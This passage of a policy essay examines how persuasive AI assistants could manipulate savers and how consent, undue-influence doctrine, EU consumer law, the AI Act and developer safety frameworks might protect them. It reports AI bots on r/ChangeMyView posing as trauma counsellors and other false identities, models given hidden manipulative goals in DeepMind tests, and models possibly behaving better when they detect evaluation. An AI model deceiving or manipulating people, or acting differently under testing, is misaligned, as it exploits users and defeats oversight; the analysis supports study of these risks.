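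Advance consent works differently when it permits more influence instead of less. Suppose the saver agrees today that the assistant may use any method of persuasion next year, even if they object then. Medical ethics gives little support for holding them to that agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that a capable patient's refusal stands even if she has repeatedly consented before, and research volunteers can withdraw at any point. Advance directives take effect when a patient has lost the capacity to decide, but a saver who wants the assistant to stop still has that capacity.

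Savers who use a very persuasive assistant can reasonably ask their bank to wait before acting on a yes but to act on a no immediately. Like Ulysses's order that his crew ignore his later request for release, this instruction may be open to the objection that it lets others override what a competent adult says they want now. The savers have a reason to accept this, because the assistant's persuasion makes a yes poor evidence of what they want, while a no remains good evidence.

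In the earlier example with 20 variants of a message, the buyers were 99 savers who wanted the bond and 88 who didn't. Suppose, using invented figures, a week's wait leads half of the 88 to change their minds, along with 5 of the 99. Then 94 of the remaining 138 buyers want the bond, or 68 percent instead of 53. The follow-up in the British experiments came months later, so it doesn't measure how much of the AI's effect fades in a week. The assistant would also have to stay quiet during the wait, because otherwise it could spend the week reassuring the saver.

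The delay prevented five people who wanted the bond from getting it. A total ban on such purchases would do far more harm, because it would also stop the other 94. People sometimes have good new reasons to change an old plan, and a short delay lets them act on those reasons, while an overly strict commitment to the old plan doesn't.

### An experiment without permission

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose almost four million members invite others to argue against their opinions. Members award a symbol called a delta to a reply that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes how language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament.

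For some posts, a model first inferred the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Replies that used these profiles earned a delta 18 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for ordinary AI replies, 9 percent for replies from a model trained on previously successful comments, and about 3 percent for replies from human users. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers replied to 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that users did not later delete.

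This audience had asked for persuasion and could take as long as it liked over each reply. Even among the most successful kind of AI reply, fewer than one in five earned a delta. The moderators still objected on behalf of everyone, including people who had read a reply and dismissed it. If consent mattered only because it helps people judge influence, most users would have had little to complain about.

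The moderators explained why in a statement, which the AI Incident Database has preserved as *META* (2025). Users had come to debate with people, under rules that banned undisclosed AI. They had agreed to have their opinions challenged, but not to take part in an experiment or to let anyone search their old posts for personal details. The profiling barely improved the success rate, but it wronged people just as much as if it had worked. Swissinfo reported separate concerns that the profiling might have broken data protection law.

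The accounts often made false claims about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of their comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor of abuse. AI had written the comments, so none of these claims could be true of their author. Another language model labelled the comments, though the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

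The researchers told one of their models that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy because the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The people it profiled did not know about this.

The researchers defended the experiment in a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That study harmed nobody, but it couldn't show how real users would respond to a live account.

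Research ethics allows some studies without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the conditions. The risk must be low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the study. Afterwards, researchers must tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. Research on a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for it, which in the Reddit study meant the moderators. Hurst thinks that study was probably not low risk because the AI pretended to be a trauma therapist, but she admits that an ethics committee might not have foreseen this.

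Permission from the moderators would have protected the trust among the forum's members, which individual users could not give up on each other's behalf. If half of the members had agreed to debate with hidden bots, the other half would still have lost a place where they could expect to meet people. Retraction Watch reports that Sara Gilbert of Cornell University wrote on Bluesky that the study had damaged this trust. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future research rules may need to require consultation with communities as well as individual consent.

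The users' claim had consequences even though nobody had to prove that the AI had manipulated anyone. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The committee has since promised stricter reviews.

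The forum's community had, in a sense, bound itself in advance by banning undisclosed AI before the bots arrived. The moderators who enforced the ban were not the people the bots were trying to persuade. The ban failed to keep the bots out because nobody recognised them. According to the researchers' draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. The moderators found out in March 2025, when the researchers told them as part of a disclosure step in the approved study. A company or political campaign running the same accounts would have had no such step.

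## Which legal protections do not depend on the person's judgement?

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView could ban the Zurich accounts, but unlike regulators and courts, they could not fine anyone or reverse a sale. Some of the rules that regulators and courts enforce protect people even if they never understood how a company influenced them. Others still depend on the person's judgement because of how a legal test is worded.

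### Consent that permits less

Solove argues in *Murky Consent* that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. American companies usually post a privacy notice and treat everyone who fails to object as having agreed. Websites began doing this voluntarily in the late 1990s, and in 1999 Congress passed a law requiring financial institutions to give customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some data sharing. European law requires a positive act, such as ticking a box. Solove prefers that but thinks it fails too, because thousands of organisations ask for consent and even experts can't fully understand what an algorithm will do with someone's data.

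Solove proposes accepting that consent is weak and reducing what it permits. Under what he calls "murky consent", a company would get only a limited licence to use the data, and a regulator or court could later find even that licence invalid. Reformers usually try to make consent more genuine, for example by shortening the notices, but Solove considers this futile because a short notice about a complicated practice is too vague to inform anyone. He would still keep consent, because some people do want to trade their data for a discount, and a government that decided every use of data in advance would control too much of their lives.

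Four duties would limit what a company could do with murky consent. For the savings assistant, they might work like this:

| Solove's duty | What it could mean for the savings assistant |
|---|---|
| Obtain consent appropriately | The company doesn't hide the refusal button or have the assistant talk the saver into sharing records |
| Respect reasonable expectations | An assistant that reads the records to answer a question doesn't also watch them for a bad month |
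| Loyalty | The company doesn't use the records against the saver's interests |
| Avoid unreasonable risk | The assistant doesn't steer the saver's emergency fund into a five-year bond, even if the saver agrees |

A very good persuader could weaken some of these duties. Someone has to recognise an inappropriate request for consent, which is the same problem Bard's ethics board faced. If assistants routinely watch people's accounts and tell them that this is normal, people will come to expect it, and the duty based on their expectations will protect them less. The duties of loyalty and of avoiding unreasonable risk should be harder to weaken, because an outsider can check the product and the company's incentives without knowing what the saver was thinking.

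Solove limits the argument to privacy, but much of it applies to persuasion. In the earlier example with 20 variants of a sales pitch, only 53 percent of the people who said yes wanted the bond. A yes that unreliable might justify a purchase that the saver can cancel free of charge for a month, but it seems a poor basis for locking up their money for five years.

### When trust shifts the burden of proof

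Under the English doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a gift or contract that someone made under another person's sway, even if nobody lied. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave almost all her property to its head. The Court of Appeal held that she could have reclaimed what remained of it if she had not waited about six years after leaving to claim it.

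The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together in 2001. In most of them, a wife had offered the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business. When the bank tried to take the home, she argued that her husband had pressured or misled her.

Lord Nicholls explained that a person who alleges undue influence must prove it, but can do so indirectly. It is normally enough to show that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that she acted freely, or the court will infer that she did not. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, but not marriage, the law takes the influence for granted and she need only show that the transaction calls for an explanation.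 The court requires a stronger explanation the worse the transaction is for her.

This method suits AI persuasion because the court doesn't have to reconstruct how anyone's mind changed. It would apply to the saver roughly as follows:

| What the court asks | A wife who guarantees her husband's debts | A saver who buys the five-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| Did she or they trust the other party with money matters? | Yes, if she left such decisions to him | Yes, if they have consulted the assistant for a year and usually followed its advice |
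| Does the transaction call for an explanation? | Usually not, since a wife often has good reasons to support the family's business | Not if they had spare cash, but probably if they used their emergency fund while owing money on a credit card |
| Can the other party show a free decision? | Perhaps, if she had good independent advice | Perhaps, if someone unconnected with the company advised them |
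| What happens if not? | The court can set the guarantee aside, if the bank should have taken precautions and didn't | The court can cancel the purchase |

Trust raises a legal difficulty because the saver trusts software, while the doctrine concerns relationships between people. A court could reasonably treat reliance on the assistant as reliance on the company that offers it as an adviser. A first-time user would have more trouble showing trust. In the British experiments, AI changed the opinions of people who had no previous contact with it, and the doctrine would do little for someone in that position.

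Requiring a suspicious transaction, such as one in which a person signs away their house, leaves a larger gap because the doctrine misses small losses spread across many people. Suppose the assistant persuades a saver to put £10,000 into a bond that pays half a percentage point less than a rival. The saver loses £50 a year, or about £250 over five years, and no judge would think such an ordinary purchase needed explaining. If the assistant did this to a million savers, they would lose about £250 million between them over the five years.

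Where it does apply, shifting the burden of proof changes who wins. Neither the saver nor the company can prove whether the saver would still have bought the bond after talking to a neutral assistant, so the side with the burden loses. Putting the burden on the company also gives it a reason to keep transcripts and test its assistant, which is evidence only the company can collect.

### What independent advice has to achieve

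The banks in *Etridge* had not themselves influenced the wives, so the Lords also had to decide when a lender should take precautions. They held that a bank must do so whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, or whenever any guarantor's relationship with the debtor is not commercial. This duty applies even if neither the bank nor the guarantor suspects anything wrong.

As a precaution, the bank usually obtains written confirmation from a solicitor who has advised the wife. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, in person, and explain in plain language what the documents mean, including that she could lose her home. The solicitor should also discuss the sums involved and what she could afford to lose, tell her that she has a choice, and ask whether she wants to go ahead. The bank must give the solicitor the financial information needed.

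A similar rule for AI advisers could require outside advice whenever the company behind an assistant earns money from a large purchase the assistant recommended. The rule would apply even if the saver did not realise that something was wrong. As in the rule about the husband, the outside adviser would talk to the saver while the assistant was switched off.

Lord Nicholls warned that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence, so proof that a client received legal advice doesn't settle whether she acted freely. A solicitor mainly makes sure that the client understands the transaction, and normally can't veto her decision. The solicitor should refuse to continue only when it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

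This is a serious limit if the persuader is very good. A saver who has just heard 37 facts in favour of the bond could explain the product well and give sensible reasons for wanting it, so they would easily pass the solicitor's check. To protect them, an outside adviser would have to supply the missing facts and give an opinion on whether to buy, which takes longer and costs more than explaining a document. The Lords deliberately kept the solicitor's task modest because they also wanted couples to be able to borrow against their homes without great expense.

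### Making the adviser loyal

A duty of loyalty would address the premise that the assistant has aims the saver would reject on reflection. The law already places such duties on fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, who must put someone else's interests before their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies which collect our data while we depend on them should owe us duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin's version is fairly light. The companies could still make money from the data but could not use it to betray the people who trusted them.

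*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes forbidding companies from handling data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Because the duty covers design, it could also cover how an assistant argues.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted that a duty of loyalty to users could work for the large internet platforms. The directors of a typical American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. Their deeper objection was that a platform funded by targeted advertising earns more by keeping people hooked and collecting more of their data, whereas a doctor can earn a good living by treating patients well. A strict duty of loyalty would make the platform's business unlawful, and a loose one would change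 little. Khan and Pozen also feared that talk of loyalty would distract lawmakers from reducing the platforms' power more directly.

Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law. They can't ignore a pollution limit to please shareholders, and they couldn't ignore a statutory duty to users either. The purpose of the duty would be to make some ways of earning money unlawful. Lawmakers could also break up dominant companies. Richards and Hartzog answer the complaint that the general duty is vague by proposing more specific rules under it, for activities such as personalising a service or influencing its users.

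The replies deal well with the shareholder problem. The objection about business models is stronger for a free service that depends on advertising than for financial advice, where lawmakers have already changed how the industry earns its money. From the end of 2012, Britain banned financial advisers from taking commission on new investment advice to ordinary customers. The ban removed one reason to make a bad recommendation, so regulators didn't have to decide whether a particular customer had resisted a sales pitch.

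Charging savers a subscription would not remove every conflict of interest. A company funded by subscriptions gains when people become attached to its assistant, and Kirk and colleagues found that people can grow more attached to an AI even as they enjoy it less. A bank that sells only its own bonds would have a reason to recommend them even without a commission.

Loyalty is also hard to define when the adviser can change what the person wants. An assistant that has taught a saver to admire prudence could claim to serve their wishes by selling them the bond. Courts could instead judge the saver's interests from their debts, income and need for cash, but they would then sometimes overrule the saver's real tastes. It would be safer to start with clear conflicts, such as an assistant whose training rewarded it for sales that left customers worse off. A company may also sincerely instruct its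 assistant to be loyal and still get a disloyal one, so a duty based only on the company's intentions would miss some of the danger.

### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

EU consumer law presumes a more capable person than the cases on undue influence do. A commercial practice is generally unfair if it falls below professional standards and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Courts describe this consumer as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, but the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that people often don't behave this way online.

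The test is not a statistical one, according to the introduction to the 2005 directive that contains it. Judges decide for themselves how a typical consumer would react. A judge may imagine a careful saver who looks up rival rates before buying, and conclude that the assistant's sales pitch would not have misled that saver. The judge has then decided the case on the evaluation assumption, regardless of what real savers did.

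Natali Helberger, Orla Lynskey and colleagues rejected this view in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), a report for the European consumer organisation BEUC. They start from digital asymmetry. The company designs the setting in which customers choose, knows a great deal about them, and can keep experimenting until something works, while each customer sees only their own screen. They argue that everyone is potentially vulnerable under these conditions, so the law should stop treating vulnerability as a feature of a few groups such as children or people with disabilities.

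Others have turned this into legislative proposals. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC asks lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect everybody's potential vulnerability online. The Dutch consumer regulator, quoted by Conventus Law, has proposed defining consumers as people with limited time and attention who often rely on mental shortcuts. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) suggests that exploiting digital asymmetry should itself count as a breach of professional diligence. This last proposal would help the saver most, because a court could then focus on what the company did instead of how well the saver coped.

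*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends keeping the "average consumer" standard and clarifying it in line with recent judgments. This is a bigger change than it sounds, because in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that biases can impair the average consumer's decisions, though it kept the usual description of that consumer. The case concerned Compass Banca, a lender that had offered Italian customers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy. The court also allowed national regulators, once they have found a sales practice unfair, to order a reasonable gap between signing the two contracts.

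If judges follow that ruling, they can use experiments to learn how reasonably careful people behave. A company would struggle to argue that an attentive saver would have resisted its assistant, given that specialist analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time. CERRE's approach could therefore protect the saver fairly well without a new definition. But judges would still have to estimate the average reaction to a message that the assistant may have written for only one person.

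The claim that everyone is vulnerable also has a drawback, because it puts a saver who is merely busy in the same category as a saver with dementia, who needs much more protection. The law would still need some special rules for people in greater danger. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), another think tank, warns that broad ideas of vulnerability could conflict with the principle in EU privacy law that companies should collect as little data as possible. This is a good objection to rules that make a company find out who is ill, lonely or in debt. It is weaker against a rule that protects everybody, since the company could follow that rule without learning anything about the customer.

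Helberger and colleagues also want companies to carry more of the burden of proof. Osborne Clarke describes a proposal to reverse the burden where a consumer would face disproportionate difficulty, and notes that the EU's new Product Liability Directive already eases the burden in technically or scientifically complex cases. The saver would face such difficulty because the company holds the training records and knows what its assistant told everyone else.

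Reversing the burden in every case would make even honest advice risky to give. Neutral AI advisers often helped people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, and savers would lose that help if companies stopped offering it. The approach in *Etridge* suggests shifting the burden only when the saver relied on the assistant and something about the sale looks wrong. A commission could count as a warning sign, which would let the rule cover some of the ordinary purchases that undue influence does not.

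### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026. The regulation would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state, starting a year after it enters into force. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published the next day, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position.

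The Commission has moved only part of the way towards Helberger and colleagues' position on vulnerability. Besides age, disability and credulity, the new test would include a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, is less satisfied, and stresses that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. A saver who has just lost their job might pass the new test, but one who is only tired after work, or only dealing with an extremely persuasive assistant, probably would not.

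Article 10 may matter more to the saver. It would forbid any company to design or run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It also lists ten designs that would always be unlawful, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator that found one of these wouldn't need to show that it had changed anyone's mind. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law.

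Such a list works well for buttons and menus, because an inspector can see a fake notification on the screen. Manipulation in conversation is harder to list. An assistant that brings up the bond again after the saver has said no may break the rule against repeated requests, but one that gives a slanted selection of true facts uses no obvious trick. The general ban might cover that selection, since a chatbot is also an interface. But a court would have to decide what counts as manipulation, and philosophers' definitions classify the case of the 37 facts differently.

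The option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the article on advertising doesn't include this ban. The article bans advertising based on sensitive data, such as health records, or on profiles of people the company knows are minors. Bank balances are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so an advertiser could apparently still use signs of financial trouble to target people, unless another rule prevented it.

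For features that encourage compulsive use, including some kinds of AI interaction, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered but rejected turning these features off by default, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners and objects that people would again have to protect themselves. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that such features stay off until people switch them on. An off switch relies on the user's choice, and a saver who has grown fond of the assistant may not want to use it.

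The proposal would let the Commission fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. It would also let member states keep stricter rules for financial services, so a country could still ban commissions on savings advice.

### What Article 5(1)(a) asks a regulator to prove

The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation, and has done so since 2 February 2025. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies to any AI system, including a general-purpose chatbot, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, breaks the definition into parts, and a regulator would need evidence for each:

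| What the regulator must show | Possible evidence | Why it may be hard |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Transcripts, instructions and training records | A selection of true facts may not count as any of these |
| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Documents that reveal the aim, or experiments that reveal the effect | A company that trained its assistant only on sales may never have written down such an aim |
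| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | Tests of what users understood | Users may know more about the bond than they did before |
| It thereby leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Comparisons between groups of users | Nobody can observe what one saver would have done without the assistant |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Records of losses | Each saver may lose only a little |

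A company's aim would be easiest to prove when the company has written it down. Sabour and colleagues' manipulative adviser, for example, had instructions that rewarded it for steering people to a bad option. A regulator who found instructions like these would have strong evidence of intent to distort decisions. The article covers an aim "or" an effect, but its wording leaves some doubt about whether a regulator who proves the aim must also prove that anybody decided differently. Because the article refers to likely harm, the regulator probably needn't wait until savers have lost money.

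The requirement of impaired decision-making is hardest to apply to an assistant that is very persuasive but truthful. A regulator could quiz savers who had talked to the assistant and compare them with savers who had read a balanced leaflet. The assistant's users would do very well on a quiz about the 37 facts it gave them, but probably badly on one about the dozen it left out. The regulator would first have to find those missing facts, and could spend months doing so, while the saver had only 15 minutes. A court would then have to decide which quiz measures an informed decision.

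The company could also argue that it impaired nothing, because the saver is as able as before and only the task is harder. That seems too narrow, since a person's ability to do something normally depends on the conditions. Someone who can cross a quiet road may be unable to cross a motorway. If courts accept the company's reading, the ban will mainly cover tricks that confuse or distract people. If they reject it, they will need a way to tell unfair difficulty from the ordinary difficulty of arguing with an expert.

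Part of the act's introduction supports the broader reading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even when people know about a subliminal technique but can't resist it. Telling the saver about the technique would not make it lawful. This rejects unusually clearly the idea that notice makes manipulation acceptable, and it fits the evidence that most notices do little to reduce an AI system's influence.

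The ban still leaves a role for notice. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission expects chatbot companies to take proportionate measures against harmful manipulation before they release a product. Its examples include safer design, technical safeguards, transparency and user control. A company might rely mostly on the last two because they are cheap, and a regulator would then have to argue that they were inadequate.

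Under the guidelines, developers may study manipulative techniques before a product goes on sale, but this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A bank that tried different sales pitches on its customers therefore couldn't avoid the ban by calling the trial research and development.

The ban also requires significant harm, which is another obstacle for the saver. Losing £250 over five years may not qualify, even if a million people lose the same amount. However, the article mentions harm to groups, and the act's introduction says that harm can build up over time. The introduction also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban seems best suited to severe cases, such as an assistant that deceives people into investing their life savings in a fraud.

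A saver who lost money could complain to a regulator, but the act itself gives individuals no right to compensation. Courts would therefore probably apply the test mainly when a company appealed against a fine or a consumer organisation sued. According to the Commission's guidelines, a practice that this ban doesn't cover can still break other EU laws, so the saver might do better under consumer law, which doesn't require the losses to be significant.

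### What Article 50 requires companies to disclose

The act's disclosure duties, in Article 50, are newer and have applied since 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) describes their purpose as helping people to recognise AI and so reducing the risk of deception and manipulation. Some providers of older systems that generate content had until 2 December, which has now passed, to comply with the rule on marking it, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

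Companies must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect. Separate rules cover deepfakes, emotion recognition and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The European Commission approved the content of its guidance on 20 July. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) states that the guidance would apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready. The duties could take effect before then, and Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

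Article 50 mainly requires the savings assistant to tell the saver at the start that it is an AI. It doesn't require the assistant to disclose the commission, how it tailors its arguments or which comparisons it left out, though financial and consumer law may require some of this. The notice that the AI Act guarantees the saver is therefore the kind that had the least effect in the experiments on persuasion. It is still useful against impostors, such as the bots on r/ChangeMyView or a caller with a cloned voice, but only if the people behind them obey the law.

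A company doesn't have to give this notice if the use of AI would already be obvious to someone who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, which is again the average consumer. This exception will usually do no harm when a savings assistant has a robot's name and face. A company would have a hard time claiming it for a telephone voice that sounds exactly like a bank clerk.

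## What limits on AI systems, and what outside help, could take over?

Fines and cancelled sales usually come after the persuasion has worked. Companies and regulators can also step in earlier, by limiting what an assistant may do or by having someone other than the user judge its advice. These structural safeguards still work when the user can't judge the assistant's influence. But someone still has to judge it or decide in advance what to forbid, and a good enough persuader may persuade that person too.

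### Limits on the assistant

| Limit | Who judges instead of the saver | How a better persuader could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No training for persuasion or engagement | Whoever inspects the training records | It becomes persuasive through general ability |
| Less memory and personalisation | Whoever decides which data it may use | It learns the same facts by chatting |
| Caps on message length and speed | Whoever sets the cap | It spreads its case over more conversations |
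| Both sides argued at full strength | Still the saver, but with more facts | It picks a question on which neither side helps |
| Asking for the saver's view first | The saver, before hearing the pitch | It shapes that view in earlier conversations |
| No AI persuasion in set decisions | Lawmakers, in advance | It persuades people before the decision begins |

An inspector could enforce a ban on training for persuasion by checking whether the company rewarded the model for sales or for keeping people talking, without reading any conversations. The ban could make a difference because, in the 2025 political experiments, a change in post-training affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would have.

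But companies keep adding computing power, so models would become more persuasive even if nobody trained them to persuade. Companies can also teach persuasion by accident. Linch gives flattery as an example of influence that can come from training without the model planning it. Training on users' ratings can produce flattery, but banning the use of ratings would also make models less useful. El-Sayed and colleagues list human feedback among the possible remedies for manipulation, since raters could mark manipulative replies down. This remedy also relies on the evaluation assumption, because the raters would have to recognise manipulation.

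Limits on personalisation would achieve little in politics, where tailoring hardly mattered, but perhaps more in finance. In Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment, tailoring only the framing of the AI's arguments was enough to change people's rankings. A regulator could therefore let an assistant use a saver's records to work out which products suit them, but not to decide how to argue for one. One program could read the records and draw up a shortlist, and another without access to them could explain it. The explanations would be less relevant to the saver's life, and a skilled persuader could still get much of the same information by asking a few friendly questions.

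Caps on reply length and speed have the most direct evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and about 51 words per reply, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, but it kept about 70 percent of its effect on opinions.

A 51-word cap would frustrate people who only wanted to know an interest rate, and it would be too short to explain a mortgage. Regulators could apply the cap only to messages that argue for a product, but someone would then have to separate arguments from explanations. A company could also get around the cap by holding three capped conversations, which would contain about as many claims as one uncapped conversation.

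Making the assistant argue both sides at full strength would give the saver the dozen facts missing from its pitch. Turner suggests something similar for analysts, who can write standing instructions that make an AI agent point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. But the saver still has to do the judging, and has more to read. The correct side won't necessarily win a fair debate either. In Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, arguing for the truth gave the AI no consistent advantage. If two equally persuasive cases cancel out, the saver is protected from a one-sided push but still doesn't know which side is right. A debate about which of two bonds to buy also wouldn't help a saver who should be paying off a credit card, because it leaves that option out.

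Asking for the saver's view first is easy and may help a little. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, analysts who had already taken a side kept it 40 percent of the time when the agent argued against it, while 14 percent of all analytical decisions went against the agent. The analysts who took a side early may have felt more strongly to begin with, so asking everyone first might help less than this suggests. If a company stored each saver's first answer, a regulator could also see how often conversations with the assistant changed it, and in which direction.

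A ban on AI persuasion in particular decisions, such as votes, wills and consent forms, doesn't require anyone to detect influence at the time. English law already has such a rule for people who witness a will, who normally lose any gift it leaves them, whether or not they influenced its author. Lawmakers could similarly stop an assistant that helps draft a will from suggesting who should inherit. The ban would mainly hurt people who want help. For example, a voter who asks for a plain comparison of two tax plans might be refused because the AI company fears breaking the rule.

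A persuader could respond to the ban by starting months before it applies. Kalla's experiment suggests that, at present, this would be much less effective than one open conversation. A future system might be better at slow persuasion.

### Measuring manipulation before release

Developers can also test a model for manipulation before the public uses it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The tests covered public policy, finance and health. In the financial test, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice with the model or, in the control group, read cards that favoured one fund. After dividing the money again, they could stake a small bonus on their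 choice.

The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. Half of the time, its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics. The rest of the time, they told it not to deceive people or make things up. The researchers measured two things:

- Efficacy is how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them, compared with people who read the cards.
- Propensity is how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. Another language model did the counting, and only in the policy conversations.

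The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when not told to. But in the financial test, the instruction to manipulate did not significantly increase how many people reversed their preference or staked money. With or without the instruction, the model did better than the cards on those measures. The instruction helped only to strengthen preferences people already leaned towards.

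Across the whole study, the number of tactics a model used did not consistently predict how much it changed people, so counting tactics, though easy, is not a reliable way to test new models. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that psychological tactics added little to the influence of an adviser with a hidden aim. A company that tested only for tactics could therefore approve a very persuasive model that uses few of them.

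Testing on people is slower, and results from one country may not hold in another. The Indian results differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Simulated users can't easily replace real people, because the model used more manipulative tactics on the simulated users. Researchers also can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it, so the funds were invented and the stakes were small.

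A persuasive model might also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not in its chapter on manipulation.

### What a threshold triggers

A test protects people only if a bad result has consequences. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations and so cause harm on a severe scale. Google published this version in April, and it was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change. The process works like this:

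1. A lower alert threshold warns Google that a model may soon reach the main one. Google then assesses the risk and plans a response, which may simply be to move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the main one.
2. If a model reaches the main threshold, Google develops safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring and checks on users' identity, and tests whether people can get round them.
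3. Google writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. An internal governance body must accept that argument before Google releases the model to the public.

Google also recommends stronger security to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing such a model. Reaching the threshold therefore triggers more work and a decision, but it doesn't rule out release.

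Google DeepMind is the main judge at every step. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls the update an improvement but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The Gemini 4 Argon report partly addresses this criticism, since its roughly 15-page chapter on manipulation includes independent external testing.

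Another feature of the framework also weakens the protection. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, because its own model would then add less risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others to justify a release, and the threshold restrains none of them.

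The other weakness is that, after fully assessing a new frontier model before its first public release, Google reassesses later versions only if it finds a meaningful gain in capability that could undermine its earlier conclusion. It looks for such gains partly in general benchmark scores. Those scores may not reveal a gain in persuasiveness, since a change in post-training can make a model much more persuasive without making it much better at mathematics or programming.

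The framework would also do little for the saver, because it is meant for severe harm and a slightly worse bond is a small loss. One of Google's reasons for not recommending even tighter security is that society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. If that defence includes people's ability to recognise and resist manipulation, the threshold also relies on the evaluation assumption.

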